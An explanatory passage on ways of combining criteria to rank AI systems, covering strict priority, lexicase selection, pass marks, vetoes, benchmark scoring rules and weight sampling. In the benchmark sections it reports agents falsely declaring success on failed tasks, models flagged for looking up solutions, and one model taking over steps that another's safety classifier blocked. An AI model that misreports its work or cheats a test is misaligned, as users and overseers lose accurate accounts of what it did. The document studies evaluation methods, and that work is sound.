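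The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this kind of rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder, as an account of how people choose. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he reported that people's preferences form cycles consistently and predictably under certain experimental conditions. But *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data and data from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of such cycles is lacking. This dispute is about whether people follow such a rule, and an evaluator who adopts one can still get a cycle.

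Fixed score bands prevent cycles, because two systems that each share a band with a third also share it with each other. However, a small change in a score near a boundary can change the ranking. In the banded example above, with safety first and capability second, B ranks first with a safety score of 80. With 79, it would fall into the same band as A, which is more capable, and drop to third in a ranking of C, A, B, D. C, by contrast, could lose five points without changing the ranking. If the standard error is 2 points, as assumed earlier, a repeat of the test could easily put B below the boundary. The evaluator should also set the boundaries before seeing the scores, since raising this one from 80 to 81 has the same effect as taking a point from B.

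Another repair is to measure every gap from the best score among the systems still in contention. In the example, a tolerance of 16 points on capability keeps A and B and eliminates C and D, and B then wins on safety. Removing each winner and repeating gives the full ranking B, A, C, D. This always works, but the result depends on which systems are in the table. Without A, the best capability score would be B's 75. C and D would be close enough to stay in, and C would win on safety, moving ahead of B in a rank reversal like the one under min-max scaling.

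Dolson (2023), in *Calculating lexicase selection probabilities is NP-Hard*, describes the cause of this reversal using three candidates with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.1. While the top candidate remains, the middle one ties with it and the lowest is eliminated. If the top candidate has already been eliminated, the middle one ties with the lowest.

### How steep would the weights have to be?

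When scores can take only a limited number of values, a weighted sum can reproduce strict priority exactly. If every score is a whole number from 0 to 9, we can read scores of 7, 4 and 2, listed in order of priority, as the number 742. Sorting these numbers gives the lexicographic ranking. This is a weighted sum with weights of 100, 10 and 1. For whole-number scores from 0 to 100, making each weight 101 times the next is enough. With capability first, that puts about 99% of the weight on capability, 1% on safety and 0.01% on cost-efficiency.

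A much lower weight may be enough for a particular table. In the example, a capability weight of just over 69%, with the rest split equally, is enough to produce the capability-first ranking. But adding a system with a narrow lead on capability and low scores on the other criteria could require a far higher weight.

Hnatiienko calculated how steep the weights must be to reproduce real medal tables. For Paris 2024, a silver has to be worth 5 bronzes and a gold 92. We can trace each figure to one pair of countries. Ethiopia, with one gold and three silvers, finished above Switzerland, with one gold, two silvers and five bronzes, so Ethiopia's extra silver had to outweigh five bronzes. The Netherlands won one more gold than Great Britain but 15 fewer silvers and 17 fewer bronzes, and 15 × 5 + 17 = 92. At these values the pairs would tie, so both weights must be slightly higher. Across the ten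 Olympic and Paralympic Games from 2008 to 2024, the figure for gold ranged from 43 to 160 bronzes, so weights that reproduce one Games' table could fail at the next.

With continuous scores, no fixed weights can reproduce a lexicographic ranking, because a lead on the first criterion can be so small that a gap on the second outweighs it. In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu proved the stronger result that no formula can turn two continuous scores into one real number that always preserves their lexicographic order.

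To prove this, suppose such a formula exists, and call its result u(x, y), where x is the score on the first criterion and y the score on the second. For every x, u(x, 1) must be greater than u(x, 0), so the numbers between them form an interval. The intervals for two different values of x cannot overlap, because everything with the higher x must rank above everything with the lower x. Each interval contains at least one rational number (a fraction), so every value of x would have its own fraction. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

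Evaluators can still rank any finite list of systems by strict priority and number the places. But the theorem means that no index calculated for each system from its own scores can represent strict priority over every possible pair of continuous scores.

### Arguments for and against strict priority

When safety has strict priority over capability, no gain in capability can make up for a loss of safety. This suits people who believe that convenience never justifies choosing the more dangerous system. They also need to defend only the order of the criteria, not exact weights. A committee may agree that safety comes first without ever agreeing whether its weight should be 50% or 70%.

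Strict priority also avoids several problems with weighted averages. Rescaling a criterion's scores doesn't change the ranking as long as higher scores remain higher, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose a normalisation method. Removing a system leaves the others in the same order unless the evaluator adds a tolerance. Double counting is harmless too, because a second test of the same skill, placed directly below the first, can only break ties.

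The main objection is that a tiny gain on the first criterion outweighs any loss on the others. Suppose a fifth system scores 85.1 for safety, 20 for capability and 10 for cost-efficiency. It would lead the safety-first ranking because it beats C by 0.1 points on safety, even though it trails C by 40 points on capability and 55 on cost-efficiency. Few people who say that safety comes first would accept this result. With a standard error of 2 points per score, the lead on safety could also easily be noise.

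Strict priority is easier to defend if the first criterion has only a few levels and the evaluator can measure it reliably. Several of the everyday uses that Hnatiienko lists meet these conditions: hospitals may sort patient records by urgency and then by age, and courts may sort cases by whether they have priority and then by filing date. If a safety score is continuous and noisy, setting a pass mark on safety and then ranking the systems that meet it may be closer than strict priority to what people mean by "safety first".

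### Averaging over all possible orders

If people can't agree on an order, they can consider every order and ask in what share of them system X ranks above system Y. Criteria on which the two tie never separate them. Among the rest, whichever comes earliest in the order decides the pair. In a random order, each of these criteria is equally likely to come earliest, so

share of orders with X above Y = (number of criteria on which X is better) / (number of criteria on which X and Y differ).

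In the example, A is better than B on one of the three criteria, so it ranks higher in two of the six orders. A also ranks above C in two orders, as does B, and C ranks above D in four. A and D tie on cost-efficiency and A is better on the other two criteria, so A ranks above D in all six orders.

The formula does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If no scores tie, X's average share over all its rivals is its mean win rate, one of the methods based on counting wins. Double counting is a problem here too, because the formula depends on how the evaluator has divided up the criteria. If two capability tests with the same scores replaced the capability column, A's share against B would rise from a third to a half.

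The share of orders in which one system ranks above another does not determine how often either comes first. B ranks above A in two thirds of the orders and above D in all of them, but it never comes first because C ranks above B whenever B ranks above A.

### Lexicase selection

Programmers use random orders on a large scale in genetic programming, a technique for evolving computer programs. They test a population of candidate programs on many cases, choose some as parents and alter them to produce the next generation. In a method called lexicase selection, they choose each parent as follows:

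1. Shuffle the test cases.
2. Keep only the programs that do best on the first case.
3. From those, keep only the programs that do best on the next case, and continue until one program remains.
4. If several remain after the last case, pick one of them at random.

The method reshuffles the test cases before choosing each parent. If the four systems in the example were programs and the criteria were test cases, it would pick A a third of the time and C two thirds of the time, and it would never pick B.

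Lexicase selection is useful in genetic programming because it maintains diversity. Ni and colleagues explain that it preserves specialists, programs that may have a high total error but do very well on some cases. Selecting on average performance would tend to discard these programs, although their strengths could be useful in later generations. Someone choosing a single AI system has less reason to favour specialists and may well prefer an all-rounder like B.

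When no two candidates tie for the lead on any criterion, a candidate's chance of selection is the share of criteria on which it leads. Ties for the lead make the calculation much harder because the order of the later criteria then matters. Dolson proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no fast method for solving it is known, and most experts doubt that one exists.

The proof starts from a well-known problem in this group, which is to decide whether the variables in a list of logical conditions can each be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Dolson converts any such list into a table of candidates and criteria. For each variable, considering one criterion early corresponds to true, and considering another early corresponds to false. One particular candidate can win only if some combination of settings satisfies all the conditions. A fast way to tell whether that candidate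 could ever win would therefore also solve the original problem. This construction uses lexicase selection with a tolerance, and a second step extends the result to the standard version.

With three criteria, an evaluator can easily check all six orders, but twenty criteria have more than two quintillion. Dolson suggests shortcuts, such as dropping criteria on which all the remaining candidates tie and stopping when only two candidates are left, since the pairwise formula then gives their chances. An evaluator can also estimate each system's share of first places by sampling. A thousand random orders will usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of the true share, although they may miss a system that wins only under a very small share of orders.

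Ni and colleagues' method, DALex, replaces the random order with random weights. For each choice of parent, it draws an importance score for every test case from a normal distribution with mean zero. To turn these scores into weights, it applies the exponential function and rescales the results to sum to 1. The program with the lowest weighted average error becomes the parent. If the standard deviation of the scores is 20, a typical gap of 20 between two scores makes one weight about 485 million times the other, so the most important case nearly always decides.

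The standard deviation sets where the method falls between averaging and strict priority. At zero, all the weights are equal, and B would win every time in the example. As the standard deviation rises, the results approach those of lexicase selection, which never picks B.

Ni and colleagues ran DALex with a setting of 20 on seven programming problems, 100 times each, and found no significant difference from lexicase selection. On one problem, each method succeeded in 91 runs, and on another, DALex succeeded in 83 and lexicase selection in 78. In an image-recognition test with 50,000 training images and a setting of 200, one network reached 95.3% accuracy after 9 hours of training with DALex and 95.1% after 29 hours with lexicase selection. For fitting formulas to data, where errors are continuous, a setting of 3 was enough to match the accuracy of lexicase selection with a tolerance.

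### Lexicographic recall

*Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) uses strict priority to compare search engines and recommender systems. Its method, lexicographic recall, is designed for users who need every relevant item, such as a patent examiner searching for earlier inventions. The position of the last relevant item matters most to these users because it determines how far down the list they have to read.

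The method prefers the list whose last relevant item appears higher. If the last relevant items are at the same position, it compares the second-to-last ones, and so on up the list. This ordering is called leximin and comes from the theory of fair division. Suppose one system puts the three relevant items at positions 2, 8 and 40, and another puts them at 5, 6 and 40. The last items tie, so the second system wins because its second-to-last item is at 6 rather than 8. An ordinary measure such as recall at 10, the share of all relevant items that appear in the first ten results, is two thirds for both systems and so cannot distinguish them.

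The later comparisons matter in practice because most systems return only part of the collection. Lexicographic recall treats any relevant item a system doesn't return as if it were ranked at the bottom. Two systems that each miss a relevant item therefore tie on the last position, and a measure based only on that position would often fail to distinguish between systems.

Ordinary recall measures produce ties so often because they only count the relevant items above a cutoff. If there are ten relevant items, recall at 1,000 has just 11 possible values, whereas lexicographic recall produces a tie only if all ten positions match. For two random rankings of 100,000 items, ten of them relevant, Diaz and colleagues calculated that the chance of a tie is 82.6% with recall at 1,000 and practically zero with lexicographic recall. The chance is also practically zero with average precision, a common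 measure that takes the position of every relevant item into account, so lexicographic recall has this advantage over other recall measures but not over every existing measure.

Diaz and colleagues also tested the method on results from real systems, using 15 recommendation datasets and 21 search datasets. Ordinary recall measures produced fewer ties than they had for random rankings, but still many more than lexicographic recall. Lexicographic recall agreed with recall at 1,000 more often than with any other established measure, which suggests that the two measure something similar. It was also better than the other recall measures at finding statistically significant differences between systems that returned more than 1,000 results per query, but not between systems that returned shorter lists.

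When Diaz and colleagues deleted some of the relevance labels, ties increased much more slowly under lexicographic recall than under the ordinary recall measures. But on the recommendation datasets, the ordinary measures reproduced their preferences from the complete labels at least as well as lexicographic recall did, possibly because they produced few preferences to begin with.

Positions in a list are whole numbers, so a single weighted score can reproduce lexicographic recall if the weights grow quickly enough. Diaz and colleagues give a formula in which each weight is at least n times the one before it, where n is the number of items in the collection. With 100,000 items, ten of them relevant, the weights would span about 45 orders of magnitude, but standard computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. Diaz and colleagues warn of such precision problems, and comparing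 the positions directly avoids them.

### The order of criteria in an AI judge's prompt

The order of criteria can also change the scores themselves when a language model acts as the judge. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a criterion's score depends on where the criterion appears in the judge's instructions. The judge had to score every criterion separately from 1 to 5, so the task gave no reason to treat the order as a priority ranking.

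The study used six open-weight models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families as judges. They scored 96 short stories on six criteria, including coherence and engagement, and 400 summaries of news articles on four. Xu and colleagues repeated each evaluation with the criteria in different orders, 12 for the stories and 8 for the summaries, so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position.

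A criterion's position in the list had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest and lowest mean scores across positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the dataset. The largest gap, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries, was 0.80 points on a scale that spans four. On the stories, the same model scored engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion was listed first and 0.25 below when it was listed fourth. Other judges had different patterns, so no single correction would work for all of them.

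If a criterion's position in the prompt shifts every system's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the shift differs between systems, or if an evaluator compares scores from prompts that list the criteria in different orders. The shift could also move scores across a pass mark or a band boundary.

Xu and colleagues also report that switching from a fixed order to an average over varied orders changed the top-scoring response for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. They link these changes to the order of the criteria, but two of the three datasets have only a single overall score and so no criteria to reorder. For those two, they varied the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores from 1 to 5, and the top response changed for 15% to 36% of prompts. Ties may also explain some of the changes. A judge that reads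 the same prompt ten times gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, so several responses can tie for first place, while averaging over varied orders tends to separate them. The study therefore provides good evidence that the order of criteria changes scores, but it does not establish how often that order alone changes the winner.

Averaging over several orders of the criteria removes much of the effect. It significantly improved agreement with human raters in six of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with repeating one fixed order the same number of times. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, from a correlation with human scores of 0.20 to 0.29. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, so an evaluator only needs to shuffle the criteria between runs. Xu and colleagues did not test the latest closed models, which may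 have different biases.

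## Pass marks, vetoes and worst scores

A pass mark is a minimum score that a system must meet on one criterion before its other scores count. It is a less extreme way to put safety first than strict priority.

### Raising a safety pass mark

Suppose the evaluator sets a pass mark for safety and ranks the systems that meet it by capability. In the four-system example, the ranking depends on the mark as follows.

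| Safety pass mark | Ranking by capability |
|---|---|
| Up to 55 | A, B, D, C |
| Above 55, up to 60 | A, B, C |
| Above 60, up to 80 | B, C |
| Above 80, up to 85 | C |
| Above 85 | No system passes |

The leader changes only when the pass mark rises above the current leader's safety score, which happens here at 60 and 80. B leads in the 20 points between those marks, although it never wins under strict priority. An evaluator can publish these marks in one line, just as it can publish switching weights.

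Once a system has passed, its safety score no longer affects this ranking, so its developer can't raise its rank by making it safer. Ranking the passing systems by their average on all three criteria restores some of the incentive to improve safety. B then leads at every pass mark up to 80, C leads above 80 and up to 85, and A never leads.

A gate can also put a system first that no set of weights would. If we ignore cost-efficiency and add a system E that scores 80 for capability and 65 for safety, no other system dominates E. With a safety pass mark of 65, A fails, and E leads because it is more capable than B. But no weighted average puts E first, because E beats A only if capability's weight is below 33%, and beats B only if that weight is above 75%.

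### Worst scores and leximin

An evaluator can rank systems by their worst scores instead of choosing one criterion as a gate. This gives the same ranking as raising a single pass mark on all the criteria and noting the order in which systems fail. In the example, A and D fail once the mark passes 50, and B and C fail once it passes 60. The rule penalises any serious weakness, but it ties A with D even though A dominates D.

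Leximin, which lexicographic recall applies to positions in a search result, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst scores, then the third-worst, and so on. From lowest to highest, the scores are:

- A: 50, 60, 90
- B: 60, 75, 80
- C: 60, 65, 85
- D: 50, 55, 70

B ranks above C because 75 is higher than 65, and A ranks above D because 60 is higher than 55, so the full ranking is B, C, A, D. The evaluator doesn't have to put the criteria in order, because the comparison starts from each system's own lowest score, which is cost-efficiency for A and capability for C. Leximin also respects dominance, because a dominant system's sorted scores are at least as high as the other system's in every position and higher in at least one.

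However, both rules compare scores on different criteria directly, so their results again depend on how the scores are normalised. If the evaluator measured cost-efficiency from 0 to 200, doubling every score in that column, the leximin ranking would become B, A, C, D.

Leximin can also be extreme. It ranks a system with three scores of 50 above one with scores of 49, 100 and 100. An evaluator who wants low scores to count for more, but not for everything, can use a power mean:

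M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the worst score as p falls towards minus infinity. The system with 49, 100 and 100 stays ahead until p falls to about −54, so there is a wide range of rules between averaging and looking only at the worst score.

### Vetoes on individual tasks

A veto sets a score to zero after a single failure. Applied to a system's overall score, it works much like a gate, except that the system goes to the bottom of the ranking instead of being removed from it. Several current benchmarks instead apply a veto to each task and then average over the tasks, so a single failure zeroes only that task's score.

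Shepard and Salimans built the original version of AutomationBench-AA at Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, and describe it in *AutomationBench* (2026). A program grades the agent by checking the records the agent leaves behind. In one example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a sale as won, notify the executives, and notify a support team because the customer has an urgent open case. Three more checks confirm that the agent has not sent the notice to any of three other teams.

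Zapier's official score gives no credit for partly completed tasks. Shepard and Salimans write, "Businesses do not want partially completed workflows." Their results also support this rule, because models often declared success on tasks they had failed, so a user would often not know that the work needed finishing. Anthropic's Opus did this in 72% of its failures and Google's Gemini in 91%.

In AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis gives partial credit instead: a task earns the share of objectives completed, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. Applied to the example task, the possible rules give these scores:

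| What the agent does | Share of all checks passed | All or nothing | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forgets the support team, breaks no guardrail | 83% | 0% | 67% |
| Meets every objective, but also notifies a wrong team | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows why the share of checks passed, which Zapier reports only for diagnosis, would be a poor headline score. An agent can avoid breaking guardrails by doing nothing. In late November 2026, the models with the fewest violations on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, each with 0.00 per task. These small models probably avoid violations mainly by getting little done.

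Averaging over tasks makes the rule partly compensatory again, because a model can make up for broken guardrails by completing more objectives in other tasks. One violation lowers a model's score by at most one task out of 657, or 0.15 percentage points, and a second violation in the same task has no further effect. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash had the fewest violations of the models tested at launch, 0.46 per task, and scored 42.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.5% with 0.55 violations per task. An evaluator who considers violations unacceptable at any rate would need a limit on total violations as well as a veto on each task.

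FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition, has a similar rule. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides the criteria for each task into blockers, which code must meet for a project's maintainers to accept it, and non-blockers, such as style and readability. Code that fails any blocker scores zero. Other code is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets. In version 2.0, which Artificial Analysis uses, a model also scores zero if an automated check of its actions flags it for looking up the solution.

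### Partial credit against completed tasks

Artificial Analysis publishes two main results for AutomationBench-AA. "Score" is the average with partial credit, and "Tasks Completed" is the share of tasks in which the model met every objective and broke no guardrail. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these figures for the leading model and two others on each measure:

| Score | Tasks Completed |
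|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 68.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 41.6% |
| Grok 4.6, 66.7% | Claude Fable 5.1, 32.1% |
| GLM-5.3, 62.2% | Claude Opus 5, 28.3% |

The announcement does not say that the models listed below Astra came second and third, and it gives no Tasks Completed figure for Grok or GLM. If the lists follow the rankings, Grok was less than two points behind Astra on partial credit but at least 13 points behind on finished work. Grok might then be a reasonable choice for a company with staff to finish incomplete tasks, but much less so for one that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

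Partial credit supplies 26.9 of Astra's 68.5 points. Astra completed 41.6% of the tasks, which supply the other 41.6 points, and earned an average of 46% on the tasks it did not complete.

Claude Fable 5.1's result partly reflects the work of Claude Opus 5, which takes over when Fable's safety classifier blocks a step. On Zapier's own leaderboard, where the pair completed 31.4% of tasks, Opus 5 handled about 40% of them. Zapier excludes the pair from its rankings by business area because it considers the pair not directly comparable.

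### All-pass rules

Under an all-pass rule, an answer that misses any criterion fails. *GDP.pdf* (2026) describes a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, in which a model passes a question only if its answer meets every criterion an expert set. The paper ranks models by pass rate and uses the average share of criteria met for more detailed analysis. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) applies the same rule to questions about spreadsheets.

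Such a rule makes high scores rare. The 100 tasks in GDP.pdf have 1,275 criteria, or nearly 13 each. A model with an independent 77% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 3% to 4% of tasks with 13 criteria. Surge AI, which created the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of criteria on average and passed 25% of tasks, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks.

The 11 models in those results rank in almost the same order on both measures. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 25% to 23% on the strict measure, while Claude Opus 4.8 leads by 76.94% to 76.76% on the average. Both gaps are small enough that the swap may be noise. The other nine models keep the same order, except that three tie for last on the strict measure.

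The gaps between models change much more. Kimi K2.6 meets 69% of criteria, about nine-tenths of GPT-5.5's figure, but its strict pass rate of 12% is less than half of GPT-5.5's. Three weaker models meet between 40% and 51% of criteria, yet all pass 2% of tasks. The strict measure therefore separates strong models much better than weak ones, so it has more effective weight among strong models when an evaluator averages it with other tests.

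On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a task scores zero for any material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. On AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test, Artificial Analysis gives each question five attempts and reports pass^5, which by its usual definition requires all five to be correct. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass 59% of the time. This requirement makes sense for work that has to be reliable, but a model can also lose all its credit for a question because of one grading error.

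### Ranking by the tail of the distribution

A veto catches only the failures the evaluator listed in advance. Evaluators can also compare the lowest scores that models receive across many answers. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024), Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues borrowed a method for this from finance, where an investor may accept a lower average return in exchange for a smaller risk of heavy losses.

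The method sorts each model's scores from worst to best. Model X has first-order stochastic dominance over Y if its score is at least as high at every percentile. It has second-order dominance if, for every fraction p, the average of its worst scores up to that fraction is at least as high as Y's. This average is the tail value at risk:

TVaR(p) = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the score at fraction t of the sorted list. Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy. It implies that anyone who prefers higher scores and is averse to risk will prefer X or be indifferent.

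If the three scores of B and C in the example are treated as scores for three answers, B has 60, 75 and 80, and C has 60, 65 and 85. Neither has first-order dominance, because B's middle score is higher and C's best score is higher. B has second-order dominance, because its average is at least as high as C's for the worst answer (60 for both), the worst two (67.5 against 62.5) and all three (71.7 against 70).

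With real models, even these averages often cross, so neither model dominates the other. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how far each model falls short of dominating each of the others, average the results and rank the models by that average. This always produces a ranking, but a model's place can depend on which other models are compared. Combining several metrics still requires weights. The method converts each score into its relative position among all the models' answers, then takes a weighted geometric mean.

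Nitsure and colleagues tested 12 models on 5,000 instructions with eight automatic metrics. Flan-T5 ranked near the bottom under their methods but sixth by mean win rate, which ignores how badly a model loses. Their second-order rankings also agreed fairly well with a ranking based on ChatGPT's scores (Kendall's tau of 0.7 to 0.75), while the ranking by mean win rate did not. But Nitsure and colleagues also used second-order dominance to build the ChatGPT ranking, which probably favoured their method.

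The second experiment compared the toxicity of text from five models. First-order and second-order dominance gave the same overall ranking, so the extra emphasis on the tail made no difference. The ranking did change when the toxicity score covered the prompt as well as the model's reply, with Falcon 40B moving from fourth to second.

### Where to set the cut-off

The main argument for gates is that no amount of success elsewhere should make up for certain failures. If an agent sends confidential records to the wrong customer, completing ten more tasks correctly does not undo the harm. With a weighted average, though, enough extra completed tasks would always offset the failure in the score.

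Critics can reply that a gate only moves the sensitivity from the weights to the cut-off. In the example, raising the safety pass mark from 60 to 61 excludes A, which had ranked first. This change is more abrupt than the one at a switching weight, where the two systems' totals are equal and the choice between them matters little by the evaluator's own standards. Measurement error makes the problem worse, as it does with score bands, and so does adding more gates. A system with an independent 95% chance of passing each of ten gates has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten.

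This objection is serious when a cut-off is chosen because it is a round number, but weaker when an outside standard sets it. Aircraft and medicines must meet requirements that do not depend on which competing products are on the market. In FrontierCode, the standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Lu and colleagues had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write the tasks and decide which criteria were blockers.

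An evaluator can also test whether a cut-off matches such a standard, whereas no comparable experiment could show that a weight of 20% on coding was too low. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested the cut-off for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which code passes if it satisfies automated tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing code written by agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. It cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. The result still shows that passing the tests was too low a bar for anyone who wanted code that was ready to use.

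An outside standard still involves judgement. In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote code that printed the right warnings but failed a blocker, because it sent some lines through the new logging function and others directly to the error output. The maintainer reasonably worried that a later change to the function could separate the lines. A user who only needed the program to work today might have made that criterion a non-blocker, and the same code could then have earned most of the marks.

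## Ranking when the weights are only partly known

People who rank systems together often agree on which criteria matter more, but not on how much more. Punkka (2012), in *Rank-based information in multi-attribute decision and efficiency analysis*, collects explanations from earlier research. Many people find it easier to express value judgements in words than in numbers, and a group that disagrees about the numbers, or even about the scale of measurement, may still agree on an order.

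Suppose the users in the four-system example agree that capability deserves at least as much weight as safety, and safety at least as much as cost-efficiency. This is a much weaker condition than strict priority, because it allows equal weights as well as a weight of 100% on capability. Dominance already puts A and B above D. The agreed order of weights also puts B above C, whatever the exact weights.

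### The running-average test

Averaging each system's scores over the most important criterion, then the two most important, and so on, shows which pairs of systems can be ranked from the order of the criteria alone.

| System | Capability | Capability and safety | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 | 66.7 |
| B | 75 | 77.5 | 71.7 |
| C | 60 | 72.5 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 62.5 | 58.3 |

If all of X's running averages are at least as high as Y's, and at least one is higher, then no weights that follow the criteria's order of importance can rank Y above X. This test places B above C. It doesn't settle the order of A and B, because A has the higher first average, which is capability alone, and B has the higher second and third averages. It also doesn't settle A against C or C against D.

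The proof uses the corner points of the allowed weights. With three criteria, these are all the weight on the first criterion, half on each of the first two, and a third on each. Any other weights with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0 are a mixture of the three corners, in the proportions

λ₁ = w₁ − w₂, λ₂ = 2(w₂ − w₃), λ₃ = 3w₃.

None of these is negative, because the weights are in order, and they add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃, which is 1. At each corner, a system's total is one of its running averages, R₁, R₂ or R₃. Its total under any allowed weights is therefore

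S = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃.

For n criteria, the proportions are λₖ = k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁), with wₙ₊₁ = 0. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% therefore give proportions of 20%, 20% and 60%. Combining B's running averages in these proportions gives a total of 73.5, the same as the ordinary weighted sum. If X is not behind Y on any running average, it can't be behind on the total. X is ahead if any running average on which it leads has a proportion above zero, and otherwise the two tie. If Y leads on even one running average, Y ranks ahead of X when the criteria in that average are weighted equally and the rest get zero, which is an allowed set of weights.

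Paelinck's theorem gives this description of the allowed weights. *An elementary proof of Paelinck's theorem on the convex hull* (1991) notes that methods based on the theorem can sometimes identify a preferred option without numerical weights. *Ranking with Partial Information* derives conditions for ranking pairs of options when the weights are only partly known, and applies them to materials for containing nuclear waste.

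People can also agree on only part of the order. Punkka's method accepts statements such as "cost and environmental effects are among the three most important criteria". If the users in the example agree only that capability has the largest weight, they need to check both orders of the other two criteria. That adds one running average, for capability and cost-efficiency. B has 67.5 and C has 62.5 on it, so B still ranks above C. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) surveys methods that start from incomplete preferences like these and let people refine them step by step.

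Sarabando and Dias note in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information* (2009) that weights depend on the range of the scores, so an agreed order of the criteria does too. If the evaluator tripled every cost-efficiency score, C would lead B on the last running average, 113.3 to 111.7, and the agreed order would no longer determine which of the two ranks higher. Users should therefore look at the score table when they agree on the order.

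### Turning an order into numbers

The order leaves open whether A or B comes first. One way to decide is to pick a single set of weights to represent all the allowed ones. Rank-order-centroid weights are the average of the corner points:

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n).

For three criteria, the weights are 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. A system's total is therefore the average of its score on the most important criterion, its average score on the top two, and its average score on all three. System A ranks first with 77.2, ahead of B with 74.7.

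Rank-sum weights are simpler. With three criteria, the most important gets 3 points, the second gets 2 and the third gets 1. Dividing each by the total, 6, gives the weights. Reciprocal weights start from 1, 1/2 and 1/3 and are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Weights | Capability | Safety | Cost-efficiency | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 66.7 | 71.7 |
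| Rank-sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 74.5 | 73.6 |
| Rank-order-centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 77.2 | 74.7 |

Two evaluators can therefore agree on every score and on the order of the criteria but still name different winners because they used different weighting formulas. According to *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods*, rank-order-centroid weights are often considered a reasonable choice, but some people think they overemphasize the top criteria. The gap between the formulas grows with the number of criteria. With nine criteria, the number of tests in the Artificial Analysis index, the top criterion counts about 25 times as much as the last under rank-order-centroid weights and nine times as much under rank-sum weights.

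The evidence for rank-order-centroid weights comes largely from simulations. Researchers generate many decision problems with "true" weights, hide everything about the weights except their order, and count how often a rule picks the option that ranks first under the true weights. Sarabando and Dias report that rank-order-centroid weights did best in such a comparison, with a success rate of 79% to 88%.

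How well this applies to a real user depends on how the researchers generated the true weights. If they drew them evenly from the allowed region, the test favors the rule, because an option's average total over that region equals its total at the centroid. In the example, A leads in 64% of the region and B in the rest, so choosing A would be right in 64% of such draws. But people who think capability matters only slightly more than safety have weights near the equal-weights corner, where B leads.

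Sarabando and Dias describe several other rules that don't require choosing one set of weights. Under the maximin rule, the best system is the one with the highest minimum total. This is B, which never falls below 71.7, while A can fall to 66.7. Under the minimax regret rule, the best system is the one whose largest possible gap behind the leader is smallest. This is A, which trails by at most 5 points, while B can trail by 15. A cautious user could reasonably adopt either rule, so the choice between A and B is still unsettled.

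### Sampling every possible set of weights

If people can't agree even on an order, an evaluator can consider all possible weights. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which does not ask the decision makers for their preferences. It looks for the weights that would make each option the preferred one:

1. Draw a set of weights at random.
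2. Compute the totals and rank the systems.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each system takes each place.

We can draw three weights evenly from all the possibilities by marking two random points on a line of length 1 and using the lengths of the three pieces. Ten thousand draws will usually estimate each share to within about one percentage point. With three criteria we can also calculate the shares exactly, because the possible weights form a triangle with one criterion at each corner.

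C leads whenever capability's weight is below 25%, the switching weight for B and C. The rest of the triangle is a smaller copy with sides three quarters as long, so it has 0.75², or 56.25%, of the area, and C leads in the other 43.75%. A leads where 15w₁ is greater than 20w₂ + 10w₃. This region is a corner with 15/35 × 15/25, or 25.7%, of the full triangle's area, and B leads in the remaining 30.5%. The full results are below, with rounded shares.

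| System | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 11% | 64% | 0% |
| B | 31% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 44% | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

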